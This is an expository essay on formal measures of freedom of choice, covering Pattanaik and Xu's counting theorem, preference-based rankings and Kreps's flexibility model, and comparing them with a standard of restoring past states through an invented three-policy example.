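# Measuring freedom of choice by the options people have, and whether this is better defined than restoring past states

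## Returning to a past state and keeping a set of options

Economists and philosophers have built formal measures of freedom of choice, which rank the sets of options a person could have. Most of this work concerns individuals choosing a job, a basket of goods or a way of life. The same rules are also relevant to what a society should preserve through a great change, such as a shift in the climate or the spread of a powerful technology.

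One view is that people should be able to restore a past state of the world. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) quotes a maxim from the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III that applies this view to nature: people should not disturb an ecosystem in a way that leaves them unable to "put it back as it was" if they later wish to. The other view is that people should still have a rich set of options, whether or not the past state is among them. An essay from the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, similarly urges "the preservation and expansion of civilizational optionality".

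In ordinary talk, people use "irreversible" both for losing options and for being unable to return to a past state. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) distinguished between avoiding irreversible harm by paying to stay flexible while knowledge improves and avoiding it by preserving something qualitatively distinctive, such as a species, whose loss nothing else can make up for. He thought flexibility best fits climate change and distinctiveness best fits extinction. His distinction roughly matches the two answers above, though someone may want a past state back for reasons other than its uniqueness.

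### Why nobody restores a past state exactly

A world state is a full description of how things are at one moment, at some chosen level of detail. State restoration means bringing the world back to a past state, or to one that matches it in specified respects. Nobody can bring back the past state itself, so in practice restoration means matching it in those respects.

If a society demolishes its cities, regrets it and rebuilds every street from the old plans, it still does not return to its past state. The inhabitants now remember the demolition, and some of the people who lived in the old streets have died. The work also burned fuel and gave off heat, which raised the world's total entropy, a measure of disorder, and no later work can lower that total. Such irreversibility is normal in thermodynamics. Buhr and colleagues cite the view that complete reversibility is an axiom of Newtonian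 mechanics but is unattainable in the real world.

The problem also arises in ordinary cases. Sunstein remarks that all losses are irreversible "simply because time is linear". If Jones plays tennis this afternoon when he could have worked, he can't get the working time back, and if a company drills for oil in Alaska five years late, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. MichaelA (2023) notes in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* that a person who has acted can never make it literally true that he did not. A standard that requires restoring the past exactly therefore can't distinguish harmless changes from disasters.

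A usable standard of restoration can't require an exact match, so it has to list the respects in which the later state must match the earlier one. Besides features such as forests or laws, the list has to specify how close the match must be, over what area, within what time, and whether human help counts. Two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, show that the time allowed can determine whether a change counts as reversible. In its fifth assessment report, the panel called a changed state irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. In the sixth, it compared recovery time with "the time scale of interest" instead. If a spill poisons a lake in a day and the lake clears by itself in ten years, the change is irreversible under the fifth report's definition, because recovery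 takes thousands of times as long as the damage, but reversible under the sixth's for someone concerned with centuries.

Buhr and colleagues found 91 scientific articles on human-caused environmental change that made substantive use of "reversible" or "irreversible", and 74.7% of them did not define the word. Slightly more than half tied it to a timescale of decades, centuries or millennia. The reviewers also found that authors in this literature mostly reserve "irreversible" for changes they consider bad, so the word is evaluative as well as descriptive. Manson (2007) distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the term and specified whether each is purely descriptive or partially evaluative.

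Writing the list therefore partly means judging what is worth having back, and people can dispute that judgement. They can also dispute whether a restoration was good enough. Sunstein (2018) points out in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that some losses count as irreparable because the available remedy falls short, or because outsiders cannot know whether it does. Law can settle part of this by defining a baseline, the state an assessor compares with the present one to measure a loss. Without some such decision, the claim that a past state is recoverable is neither definitely true nor definitely false.

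### Opportunity sets and freedom rankings

Under the options standard, an outcome is one of the mutually exclusive ways things can turn out, and an option is an outcome that someone can choose. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010) begins with a finite list of all the outcomes under discussion. An opportunity set, or menu, is any non-empty selection from that list, and the person or group who has it ends up with exactly one of its members. A freedom ranking orders opportunity sets by how much freedom of choice they offer. "A R B" means that set A offers at least as much freedom as set B.

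Foster typically assumes that such a ranking is reflexive, meaning that every set offers at least as much freedom as itself, and transitive, meaning that if A offers at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. He does not assume that the ranking is complete, so it may leave some pairs of sets unranked.

Completeness is hard to achieve. A list of ten outcomes yields 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 opportunity sets, which form 522,753 pairs. The most cautious ranking places one set above another only when the first contains everything in the second and something more. Few people would dispute this ranking, at least when the extra options do no harm. But it orders only 57,002 of the pairs, about 11%, and the share shrinks as the list gets longer. In much of the literature on freedom rankings, researchers try to order the remaining pairs on grounds that people can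 accept.

Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, points out two modelling choices in this framework. First, each option is a whole course of life, so options are mutually exclusive and a set of them differs from a set of freedoms. A citizen can have the freedom to travel and the freedom to worship at once, but she cannot spend the same life as both a hermit and a head of state. Second, the framework takes the list of outcomes as given, which leaves out "negative freedoms", roughly the absence of interference by others.

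### What restoration secures, and what it does not

If people can restore a past state exactly, they can still reach every outcome that was reachable from it. Let s₀ be today's world state, s₁ a later state from which people can restore s₀ exactly, and x any outcome reachable from s₀. People at s₁ can return to s₀ and then follow the route from there to x, so x is also reachable from s₁.

Outcomes tied to a date are the exception to the argument that returning to a past state restores the options it offered. "A city on Mars before 2100" may be reachable today but out of reach after a return to today's state in 2110. The argument has to leave the date out of the description of a state, since otherwise no state could recur, so it applies only to outcomes described without a date.

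Where success is a matter of chance, the argument still works, in a graded form. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted AI agents to carry out tasks without needless damage, and for that purpose they defined the reachability R(x; y) of a state y from a state x. If it does not matter how long the journey takes, R(x; y) is the highest probability of ever getting to y that any plan can achieve. Going by way of today's state is one plan among others, so it follows that

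R(s₁; x) ≥ R(s₁; s₀) × R(s₀; x).

If people at s₁ have a 90% chance of returning to today's state, and from today's state an 80% chance of reaching x, then from s₁ they have at least a 72% chance of reaching x. If they are certain to return, they are at least as likely to reach x from s₁ as from today's state. The inequality also holds for the version of the definition that gives slower routes less weight, but in that version a slow return guarantees less of their ability to reach x than a quick one does.

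The converse is false, because a later state can leave many outcomes open without any way back to s₀. For example, an emigrant who can never go home may still be free to settle anywhere on a new continent.

The argument in the favourable direction also has a problem, which matters more in practice. It requires the restored state to match the old one in everything that the route to x depends on. Suppose a town's citizens rebuild it stone for stone and exhaust the local quarry in doing so. The town looks the same, but they no longer have the stone to build a cathedral, which its founders could have built. Every actual restoration matches the past only in listed respects, so it secures an outcome only if the list includes everything that outcome depends on.

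A policy meets the restoration standard if the opportunity set it leaves includes one particular option, today's world or a close enough match. Rolston's clause "if we later wish" already has this form. Whether a policy meets the options standard depends on the whole set.

### Three policies and ten outcomes

An invented example shows the difference and will serve as a test case for every measure that follows. A society faces a great change and can adopt one of three policies. Together, the policies allow ten possible long-run outcomes.

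Under Return, people keep the means to undo the change, so they can later choose between restoring today's world and living in a world of self-governing farming regions. Under Open, no one can undo the change, but people can choose among three very different futures: the same farming regions, great cities, and settled planets. Under Managed, a single administration organises all of life, and people can choose among six versions of the society it runs, which differ only in details such as the date of the annual holiday or the design of the coins.

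| Policy | Outcomes it leaves open | Is today's world recoverable? |
|---|---|---|
| Return | today's world regained; farming regions | Yes |
| Open | farming regions; great cities; settled planets | No |
| Managed | six versions of one managed society | No |

The set for Return leaves out great cities, even though today's people could reach them, because Return does not restore today's world exactly. An exact return would include them. "Today's world regained" matches the present in its landscapes, population and institutions, but going back uses up materials that great cities and settled planets would need, as in the example of the rebuilt town with the empty quarry.

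Only Return passes the restoration test. Open and Managed both fail it, and the test doesn't distinguish between them, although most people would probably say that Open leaves its inhabitants much freer. Krakovna and colleagues similarly criticise penalties based on the return test because an agent incurs the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. The cautious ranking by inclusion leaves all three policies unranked, because none of the three sets contains another.

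### Two reasons to value a choice

How an evaluator should rank the three depends partly on why choice matters. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. In one society, it is the only career open to her. In another, she chooses it from a wide range of attractive careers. She has the same career in both, so the question is whether the other options give her anything more in the second society.

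On the instrumental view, options have value as means to something else, and a larger set can be more useful in at least two ways. It may contain something better, but this gives Jill no advantage, since her favourite career is available in both societies. It may also protect her if she is unsure of her own preferences. If she thinks she might come to prefer teaching, she benefits from having it in the set even if she chooses another career now. Sunstein's first conception of irreversibility rests on the same reasoning. An investor may buy land with gold in it even though mining is unprofitable today, because owning the land lets him mine it if costs fall.

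On the intrinsic view, having the choice is worth something in itself, even if Jill is certain what she will pick and never changes her mind. Cote (2021) states in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* that if freedom is valuable in itself, more of it is always better, other things being equal, but if it is valuable only for the sake of particular ends, more of it may be worth nothing.

Return is the best of the three policies for a person who is sure she wants today's world back and values options only as means, however many futures Open allows. If she is unsure what she or her grandchildren will want, Open becomes more attractive. If she values choice in itself, she has to give weight to options that nobody will take up, and then she needs a reason not to favor Managed, which offers the most options. Someone else might defend Return using Sunstein's second conception, because today's world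 is unlike anything else. She need not care about freedom of choice at all, so ranking the policies by freedom would not capture her reason.

Freedom rankings deal with the opportunities people have. They don't cover the process by which people choose, such as whether someone else picks engineering for Jill or the village chief presses her into it. Foster, following the economist Amartya Sen, treats that process as separate from opportunities.

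### Four questions for any measure

Cote compares the measurement of freedom with that of inflation. Economists who disagree about the inflation rate broadly agree on what they are trying to measure, namely how much prices rise. People who disagree about how to measure freedom disagree about what freedom is. An evaluator therefore cannot check a freedom ranking against an independent gauge. She can still check whether it is well defined and usable, and four questions serve for that:

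1. Can some policies satisfy the measure, and can others fail it?
2. Can an evaluator use it to compare any two opportunity sets?
3. What information does she need?
4. Does the verdict survive a redescription of the options?

Every policy fails the standard of exact restoration, so it can't distinguish between policies. "People should still have some options" has the opposite problem, since every policy meets it because an opportunity set is non-empty by definition. A ranking of opportunity sets has no pass mark, so an evaluator has to add a threshold or compare the new set with an earlier one before anything can count as a failure.

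The loose restoration test only sorts policies into two groups, while inclusion leaves most pairs of sets unordered. A ranking should have a reason behind each comparison, and completeness alone doesn't ensure this, because anyone can complete a ranking by tossing a coin for each unordered pair.

Measures of freedom of choice require very different information. Foster sorts them by what the evaluator knows about preferences, which may be nothing, a single ordering of the outcomes, or several orderings, any of which might turn out to be the person's own. Other measures require judgements about how similar the options are. The restoration test requires a record of the past state and a list of the respects in which it must be restored. All of these approaches also require knowing which outcomes are really available, which may be the hardest thing to find out for a society in the middle of a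 great change.

The options standard depends on how options are described, so it faces the same difficulty that ruled out exact restoration. MichaelA observes that a person who puts off an action can never later do exactly the same action with exactly the same effects. Strictly speaking, then, no option survives a delay, just as no past state survives a change, and whoever draws up the list must decide which differences to ignore. In the three-policy example, someone who thinks holidays and coins trivial could count the six managed societies as one outcome, which cuts the list from ten to five. Someone who cares about transport could split "great cities" into cities built around railways and cities built around canals. The restoration test also depends on description, since Managed passes if today's world is described loosely enough, say as "people living on Earth under some government".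 A measure handles this problem well if Return, Open and Managed keep their order when the list changes in these ways, or if its defenders can justify using one list over another.

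## Counting the options: Pattanaik and Xu's theorem

The counting rule ranks opportunity sets by how many options they contain. In the three-policy example, Managed comes first with six options, Open second with three and Return last with two. Most people would object to this order, since the six managed societies differ only in matters such as holidays and coins. But Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that the counting rule follows from three axioms, or conditions that a freedom ranking has to satisfy. Each axiom looks reasonable by itself.

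### The three axioms

As before, "A R B" means that set A offers at least as much freedom as set B. If A R B and B R A both hold, the sets offer the same freedom, written A I B. If only A R B holds, A offers strictly more freedom, written A P B. The set A ∪ {x} contains everything in A plus the option x.

1. Indifference between no-choice situations: any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom. In symbols, {x} I {y} for all outcomes x and y.
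2. Strict monotonicity: two options together offer more freedom than one of them alone. In symbols, {x, y} P {x} whenever x and y differ.
3. Independence: adding the same new option to two sets leaves their order unchanged. In symbols, if x is in neither A nor B, then A R B if and only if A ∪ {x} R B ∪ {x}.

Van Hees (2004) explains in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that the indifference axiom rests on the idea that a person with only one option has no real choice, whatever that option is. A second option widens her range of action and so increases her freedom. Independence is appealing too, because if A offers at least as much freedom as B, adding the same new option to both seems no reason to reverse the ranking.

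The axioms cover only sets of one or two options and the addition of one option at a time. None of them refers to counting or requires the ranking to be complete.

### From the axioms to the count

Suppose that a ranking is reflexive and transitive and satisfies all three axioms. Four steps then lead to the counting rule.

1. Exchanging one option for another makes no difference. Let S be any set, and let a and b be two outcomes outside it. By indifference, {a} I {b}. Now add the members of S to both sides, one at a time. By independence the tie survives each addition, so S ∪ {a} I S ∪ {b}.
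2. Sets of equal size tie. If A and B have the same number of options, exchange a member of A that B lacks for a member of B that A lacks, and repeat until A has turned into B. Each exchange preserves the tie, so by induction on the number of exchanges, A I B.
3. Every extra option adds freedom. Let s be a member of S and x an outcome outside S. By strict monotonicity, {s, x} P {s}. Add the other members of S to both sides, one at a time, and independence gives S ∪ {x} P S.
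4. Larger sets win. If A has more options than B, remove options from A until a set C of the same size as B remains. Then A P C by step 3 and C I B by step 2, so A P B.

To compare Return and Managed, start with {today's world} and {version 1}, which tie because they have one option each. Adding farming regions to both shows that Return ties with {version 1, farming regions}. Likewise, {farming regions} ties with {version 2}, and adding version 1 to both shows that {version 1, farming regions} ties with {version 1, version 2}. Return therefore offers exactly as much freedom as two versions of the managed society. Each of the other four versions adds more freedom, so Managed offers more than Return.

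Conversely, the counting rule satisfies all three axioms, which is easy to check. Together the four steps determine the ranking of every pair of sets. Foster points out that completeness, which is hard to get from inclusion, follows from the axioms without being assumed.

### Which axiom to give up

Pattanaik and Xu called counting the available options a "naive principle". According to van Hees, they saw their result as a sort of impossibility theorem, because if plausible axioms lead to so crude a rule, at least one of them must be rejected. They suspected the independence axiom. By indifference, {train} and {blue car} offer the same freedom. If a red car is added to each set, independence implies that {train, red car} and {blue car, red car} also offer the same freedom, even though the two cars are nearly the same option.

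Most critics take one of two approaches. Amartya Sen and others blame the result on the neglect of preferences, and they give up indifference. They see no reason to treat {teaching} and {mining} as offering equal freedom to a person who would much rather teach than work in a mine. Other critics still leave preferences out but give up independence, so that a new option adds more freedom the more it differs from those already in the set.

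Van Hees belongs to the second group. He thinks that preferences affect how valuable freedom is but aren't needed to define it. He also identified an assumption behind the counting rule. If the effect of adding an option depends on its distance from the options already present, where distance measures dissimilarity, the counting rule can satisfy his revised axioms only if every two options are equally far apart.

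Strict monotonicity might seem the easiest axiom to reject, because it says a person gains freedom even when the extra option is worthless to her. Foster weakened it to require only that adding a second option not reduce freedom. With the other two axioms in place, exactly two rankings remain: the counting rule and a trivial ranking in which all sets tie.

Foster then weakened independence as well. The axiom lets an evaluator add a shared option or remove one. Foster regards the adding half as fundamental to the notion of freedom and the removing half as questionable. If only the adding half remains, along with indifference and the weaker monotonicity, the possible rankings are "capped" counts, in which each option adds freedom up to some number k, and further options add none. In the three-policy example, all three policies tie if the cap is one or two. If it is three, Open and Managed tie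 ahead of Return, and if it is four or more, Managed ranks first, so Open never ranks above Managed.

Foster concludes that indifference is the main source of the counting rule. His result also makes the other line of criticism harder to defend. Given the tie between {train} and {blue car}, the adding half of independence alone implies a tie between {train, red car} and {blue car, red car}. A critic who accepts indifference but wants to rank {train, red car} higher must therefore reject the half that Foster calls fundamental.

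Foster thinks the usual criticism of counting options loses its force when an evaluator knows nothing that would distinguish one option from another, because she then has little besides their number to go on. He adds that this is rare, because information about people's preferences is often available.

### Carter's case for measuring quantity

The political philosopher Ian Carter has a different reason for measuring freedom by quantity, which he developed in his book *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) and reviewed in the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021). He argues that liberals value freedom as such, and not only for the particular things it lets people do. He calls this the non-specific value of freedom. If freedom has this value, it matters how much of it a person has overall, and the measure can't depend on how good her options are. Otherwise "she is freer" would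 only mean that she has better options.

Garnett, in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, lists several reasons from the liberal tradition for valuing freedom apart from what people do with it. For instance, a government may be mistaken about which options are good, and everyone may benefit from discoveries that people make by living in ways others disapprove of. Both reasons support keeping options open that nobody in charge currently thinks worthwhile.

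Carter does not endorse the plain count. He thinks Pattanaik and Xu's axioms conflate freedom, choice and freedom of choice. The indifference axiom shows why the distinction matters. Someone who can only stay in her cell and someone who can only sail round the world both have no choice, but it does not follow that they are equally free. Carter's own measure adds up the combinations of actions that a person could perform together without anyone preventing her. It measures the amount of action by the physical changes she could make to her surroundings.

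Carter hoped that this would deal with near-duplicates without any appeal to values. A shopper with twenty-one brands of washing powder need not have three times the freedom of a shopper with seven, because one brand is enough to wash her clothes, and another lets her do little more than take a different box off the shelf. But the philosopher Matthew Kramer found that Carter's formula does not discount near-duplicates in this way, because it adds up combinations of actions. Washing clothes is counted once in combination with buying the first brand and again with buying the second. Carter accepted that the formula was at fault.

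Garnett argues that even a repaired formula would miss some differences. He compares a restaurant that offers fifty varieties of wine with one that offers fifty merlots. The first offers much more variety, yet drinking a bottle of chianti has almost the same physical effects as drinking one of merlot. Physical extent may therefore measure variety fairly well for policies like Open, where settling planets would involve far more change than redesigning coins, but badly for choices whose importance is not physical.

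The economist Robert Sugden raised a more basic objection in 2003. A physicist, a biologist and an artist would each describe the amount of change in the world differently, and he saw no neutral reason to prefer the physicist's description. He concluded that no measure can capture the freedom to live in original ways, because whoever designs the measure has to assume what people might reasonably want to choose.

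In reply, Carter distinguishes three properties that a concept of freedom might have. It is value-free if its definition contains no ethical terms. It is value-neutral to the extent that it does not favour one ethical position over others. It is value-independent if someone can justify the definition without giving ethical reasons. Carter claims only that a measure of overall freedom should be value-free, and he accepts that ethical reasons may lie behind the decision to measure physical action. He thinks Sugden's argument rules out value-independence but not the other two properties.

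Garnett thinks this reply partly misreads Sugden but is essentially right. People who value opportunity have reasons for doing so, and they can use those reasons to decide which conception of opportunity to measure. He recommends that an evaluator consider the value of particular options, their variety and their number. He includes number because judgements of variety depend on how people with particular interests divide up the world, and a government that wants to stay neutral shouldn't rely on those judgements alone. He leaves open how much weight number should get, but suggests that it may be relatively small. This conclusion is much weaker than the counting rule, and if number gets a small enough weight, Open could still rank above Managed.

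### How finely to divide the options

An older objection applies to any count of options, however much weight it gets. Isaiah Berlin wrote that "possibilities of action are not discrete entities like apples", so nobody can list them all. Garnett (2007), in *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, takes a version of the problem from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. She argues that anyone can divide the liberty to seek public office into as many smaller liberties as they like, and can make one set of liberties as numerous as any other by describing its members more specifically.

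Part of the difficulty is double counting. A darts player who can hit the bull's-eye can also hit the board, so listing both counts the same ability twice. Opportunity sets avoid this because their options are mutually exclusive, but an option can still be subdivided. For example, "farming regions" could be split into "farming regions that mainly grow wheat" and "farming regions that mainly grow rice", which are also mutually exclusive.

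One response is to stop measuring overall freedom and protect a list of particular liberties, as John Rawls proposed. Garnett argues that the same problem arises for each liberty on the list. A group that may assemble only for five minutes a year on top of a mountain is free to assemble, but it doesn't have freedom of assembly in the ordinary sense. To decide whether a group has that freedom, someone has to judge how many opportunities to assemble are enough.

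Hillel Steiner and Carter have both offered ways to make the counting coherent. Garnett considers Carter's replies the most comprehensive but thinks they fail. Garnett's own solution departs from the usual "negative" account, on which only obstacles that other people are responsible for reduce freedom. He holds that an evaluator can make sense of the number of a person's options only if she also counts the person's own ignorance and physical incompetence as obstacles, whoever caused them.

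For options that lie along a scale, a simpler remedy is to divide the scale into equal steps. If an evaluator measures how far two prisoners can walk in one-metre steps and then in half-metre steps, both counts roughly double and their order stays the same. As the steps get smaller, the counts grow without limit, but their ratio approaches the ratio of the two distances, so she can compare the distances directly.

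She has to do something like this when the sets are infinite. Suppose one constitution lets a parliament set a tax at any rate from 0 to 20%, and another allows any rate from 0 to 40%. Matching each rate in the first set with double that rate in the second pairs off all the options, so the two sets have equally many in the mathematical sense, even though the second contains all of the first and more. Pattanaik and Xu's proof doesn't apply here, since nobody can get from one range to the other by adding options one at a time. The second range is twice as large when measured by length.

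With several dimensions, area or volume replaces length. A shopper with $100, facing bread at $2 a loaf and milk at $1 a litre, can afford any combination inside a triangle whose corners are no purchases, 50 loaves and 100 litres. The triangle's area is 2,500. If bread goes up to $4 a loaf, the area falls to 1,250. Pattanaik and Xu (2000) studied how to measure freedom for continuous sets like these in *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments*. They found that different sets of axioms lead to different types of representation, so an evaluator has to choose her axioms before she has a formula.

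Volume measures violate strict monotonicity, because a single point has no length or area and so adding one isolated option leaves the measure unchanged. Return, Open and Managed, each a handful of separate outcomes, would all score zero. The result can also depend on the scale. If one vehicle can travel at any speed from 10 to 20 km/h and another at any speed from 40 to 60 km/h, the second has twice the range of speeds. But on a journey of 120 km, the slow vehicle allows any travel time from six to twelve hours, and the fast one only from two to three, so the slow vehicle has six times the range of travel times. A volume measure removes the need to decide how finely to divide the options, but the evaluator still has to justify her choice of scale.

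### Counting what a person can bring about

In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2026) apply the count to situations where the outcome depends on several people. Their mechanisms are rules, such as voting systems or procedures for assigning school places, that turn everyone's reported preferences into an outcome. They consider only strategy-proof mechanisms, in which nobody can gain by misreporting. A person's menu is the set of outcomes she could bring about by changing her report while the others' reports stay fixed, and her freedom is the number of outcomes on it.

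Suppose three people take turns choosing one object each from a set of three. The first person has a menu of three objects, the second has two and the last has one. In a yes-or-no vote, a citizen's menu contains both results if her vote decides the matter and only one if it doesn't. Her expected number of options is therefore one plus the probability that her vote is decisive. The standard indices of voting power also measure this probability. In a vote among five people where the other four are equally likely to vote either way, the probability is 3/8, so her expected number of options is 1.375.

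Basteck and Lojkine also merge two outcomes into one option for a person if she would be indifferent between them under every preference she could possibly have. If she cares only about the object she receives, all outcomes that give her the same object count as one option, however the other objects are distributed. This way of dividing options is principled but strict, because a red car and a blue car remain separate options if even one of her possible preferences ranks one above the other.

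Their main result about the count is that a person can expect a better outcome the more options her menu contains. This assumes that the other people's reports are fixed and that her preferences are drawn at random, with every strict ranking of the outcomes equally likely. More exactly, for every r, a person with a larger menu is at least as likely to get one of her r favourite outcomes, and the converse also holds.

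This follows from simple probability. If k of the n possible outcomes are on the menu, the probability that none of a person's r favourites is among them is C(n − r, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This probability falls as k rises. If a single person with random preferences could choose for the whole society in the three-policy example, the formula would give the following results.

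| Policy | Options | Chance that her favourite of the ten is available | Chance that one of her top two is available | Average rank of the best available option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed | 6 | 60% | 87% | 1.57 |
| Open | 3 | 30% | 53% | 2.75 |
| Return | 2 | 20% | 38% | 3.67 |

This is the best argument for the counting rule so far, because it gives the number of options a practical meaning. But it depends heavily on the assumption that all rankings are equally likely, which would make a person as likely to rank great cities between two managed societies with different coins as anywhere else. Real preferences probably aren't like this. Suppose instead that she ranks the five kinds of future in random order and considers coins and holidays only when comparing managed societies with one another. Her favourite is then 60% likely to be available under Open, 40% under Return and 20% under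 Managed, so Managed moves from first place to last.

Basteck and Lojkine have another theorem that doesn't require random preferences. They assume only that each outcome relevant to a person could be her unique favourite. Then one mechanism never leaves her worse off than another, whatever anyone's preferences, if and only if her menu under the first always includes her menu under the second. But this compares menus only by inclusion, so it leaves the three policies unranked.

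### The four questions

With a threshold of three options, Open and Managed pass the counting rule and Return fails. The restoration test gives the opposite results.

The counting rule can compare any two finite sets of options. With ten possible outcomes, it strictly orders about 82% of pairs of sets and ranks the rest as equal, whereas inclusion leaves most pairs unordered.

The rule also requires little information. An evaluator needs to know which options are available, but needs no record of the past, no preferences and no judgements of similarity. The rule makes no allowance for doubt about which options are available. Foster cites the economist Walter Bossert's observation that Pattanaik and Xu's framework leaves out uncertainty altogether and assumes that people have complete control over what they choose. If a society's list of options includes settling other planets, the rule gives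 it full credit for that option even if it has only a small chance of ever reaching them.

The counting rule does worst when options are redescribed. If the evaluator treats the six managed societies as one, the order becomes Open with three options, Return with two and Managed with one. If she keeps them separate and divides great cities into five types, Open comes first by seven options to six. Inclusion is more stable, because when one set contains everything in another and more, dividing the options more finely never changes which set is larger, provided the evaluator divides shared options the same way in both. To use the counting rule on the three policies, she would first have to defend one list of outcomes over the others, and the three axioms don't help her choose one.

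## Weighing the options by preferences

Amartya Sen objected that the counting rule gives a set of dreadful options the same rank as a set of good ones of the same size. In his example, which Foster discusses, one set contains a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and the other contains a bad, an awful and a dismal one.

Sen also asked what a single terrible option adds. If a person with twelve equally good options gains a thirteenth, being beheaded at dawn, the number of options rises by one. Potoms and Lauwers (2012), in *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences*, quote Pattanaik and Xu's own comment that even people who value freedom for its own sake would agree that "normally" such an option does not make anyone freer.

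Economists have since added preferences to the measure in several ways. Some use one known preference ordering, and others use a range of possible orderings. To compare their proposals on the three policies, suppose people might have any of three tastes, with the following values for the possible outcomes.

| Taste | Today's world | Farming regions | Great cities | Settled planets | Each managed society |
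|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nostalgic | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Urban | 2 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Pioneering | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 1 |

### The value of the best option

The simplest proposal, indirect utility, measures how much freedom a set of options gives a person by how good the best option in it is for her. For someone with the nostalgic taste, Return is worth 10, Open 6 and Managed 1.

Foster points out that this rule, which judges a set by its best member, assumes that a person knows her own preferences and chooses freely. If chance picked the outcome, she would care about the average value of the options, and if a mortal enemy picked it, she would care about the worst. In either case a new option could make her worse off.

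Foster derives the rule from axioms, much as Pattanaik and Xu derived the count. He replaces their requirement that all one-option sets tie with a requirement that these sets be ranked by the person's preferences. He also requires that if set A offers at least as much freedom as B and at least as much as D, it offers at least as much as B and D combined. The count violates this condition because a one-option set ties with each of two other one-option sets but ranks below the two combined. Only the indirect utility ranking satisfies both of these conditions along with the weaker monotonicity and the adding half of independence.

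Another derivation, which Ryan credits to the economist David Kreps, needs only one condition for any complete and transitive ranking, that if set A is at least as good as set B, then A is exactly as good as A and B combined. If nothing in B beats the best option in A, adding B to A makes no difference, so only the best option counts. On this measure, Jill, who prefers civil engineering to all other careers, would lose no freedom if the government closed every other profession to her.

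For a person with the nostalgic taste, any set that contains today's world ranks above any set that does not. Indirect utility then matches the restoration test, which is the special case of indirect utility where the evaluator knows that people want the past back more than anything else. For a person with the urban or the pioneering taste, Open ranks first, with a value of 10.

### Combining quality and number

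Some economists have tried to give weight to both the best option and the number of options. Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu proposed four rules of this kind in 1994:

- Utility first: the set with the better best option ranks higher, and the number of options breaks ties.
- Number first: the larger set ranks higher, and the best option breaks ties.
- Dominance: one set ranks at least as high as another only if its best option is at least as good and it has at least as many options.
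- Leximax: the evaluator compares the best options, then the second-best if those tie, and so on down. If one set runs out of options first, the other ranks higher.

All four rules rank Sen's three good options above his three bad ones. But the number-first rule ranks four dreadful options above three wonderful ones. Under all four rules, adding the option of being beheaded at dawn makes a person freer. For someone with the nostalgic taste, the utility-first and leximax rules put Return first and Managed last, while the number-first rule gives the same order as the plain count. Dominance leaves all three policies unranked, because the policies with better best options have fewer options.

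Sen proposed a more demanding rule in 1991. Set A ranks at least as high as set B if each option in B can be paired with its own option in A that is at least as good. Foster calculated that, with five outcomes and a person who is never indifferent between any two, dominance leaves about 10% of the pairs of sets unranked and Sen's rule about 15%. Both leave far fewer unranked than inclusion does.

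Potoms and Lauwers's rule compares the best option in each set and, if these are equally good, counts how many options in each set tie for best. Adding the thirteenth option to the twelve good ones then leaves the person's freedom unchanged, while losing one of the twelve reduces it. However, the rule differs from indirect utility only if she is exactly indifferent between some options, and it counts near-duplicates as separate options. It would rank all six managed societies above any five of them, even for someone who cares nothing about coins or holidays.

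Foster thinks these combinations will look ad hoc until someone explains how an option benefits a person who is certain not to choose it. His own answer is to drop the assumption that the person's choice is certain.

### Kreps and uncertain tastes

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied a person who chooses an opportunity set now and will later choose one option from it. He required that a set be at least as good as any of its subsets. He also allowed the union of two sets to be strictly better than either set alone, which indirect utility rules out. For example, a traveller unsure of the weather may prefer packing both a raincoat and a swimsuit to packing only one of them.

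One further condition completes his theorem. If adding the options in B to A brings no improvement, then adding them to A and any other options together brings none either. A complete and transitive ranking that meets these requirements behaves as though the person had a list of possible future tastes and valued each set by the best option it would offer under each of them. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, describes such a person as having uncertain beliefs about her future tastes. In Sadowski's notation, the value of a set A is

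V(A) = Σₛ μ(s) × max{uₛ(x) : x in A}.

Here s is a possible taste, μ(s) is its weight, which can be its probability, and uₛ(x) is the value of option x under that taste. The evaluator finds the best option in A under each taste, multiplies its value by the taste's weight, and adds up the results. The further condition holds for this formula because, if adding B does not improve A, then for each taste with positive weight A already contains an option at least as good as the best in B. Any larger set that includes A also contains these options, so adding B does not improve it either.

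If the three tastes are equally likely, the policies have the following values.

| Policy | Best under nostalgic taste | Best under urban taste | Best under pioneering taste | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 6 | 10 | 10 | 8.67 |
| Return | 10 | 6 | 4 | 6.67 |
| Managed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Open ranks first even though it leaves out today's world. A set containing everything in Return and everything in Open would average 10, more than either policy alone.

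An option's contribution now depends on what else is in the set. Farming regions are nobody's first choice among the ten outcomes, but under Return, removing them would lower the average by 2, compared with 1.33 for removing today's world. Without the farms, people with the urban or pioneering taste would have to live in today's world. Under Open, removing farming regions would lower the average by only 0.67, because the cities and planets suit those two tastes better.

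This also deals with duplicates. The six managed societies together are worth no more than one of them, and dividing great cities into railway cities and canal cities changes nothing if people value both kinds equally. If some people slightly prefer canal cities, the extra option raises the average slightly. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to decide how finely to divide the options, which the counting rule requires, but she needs much more information.

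That information includes the probability of each taste. Let p be the probability of the nostalgic taste, with the other two tastes equally likely. Return is worth 5 + 5p and Open is worth 10 − 4p, so Return ranks first if p is above 5/9, or about 56%.

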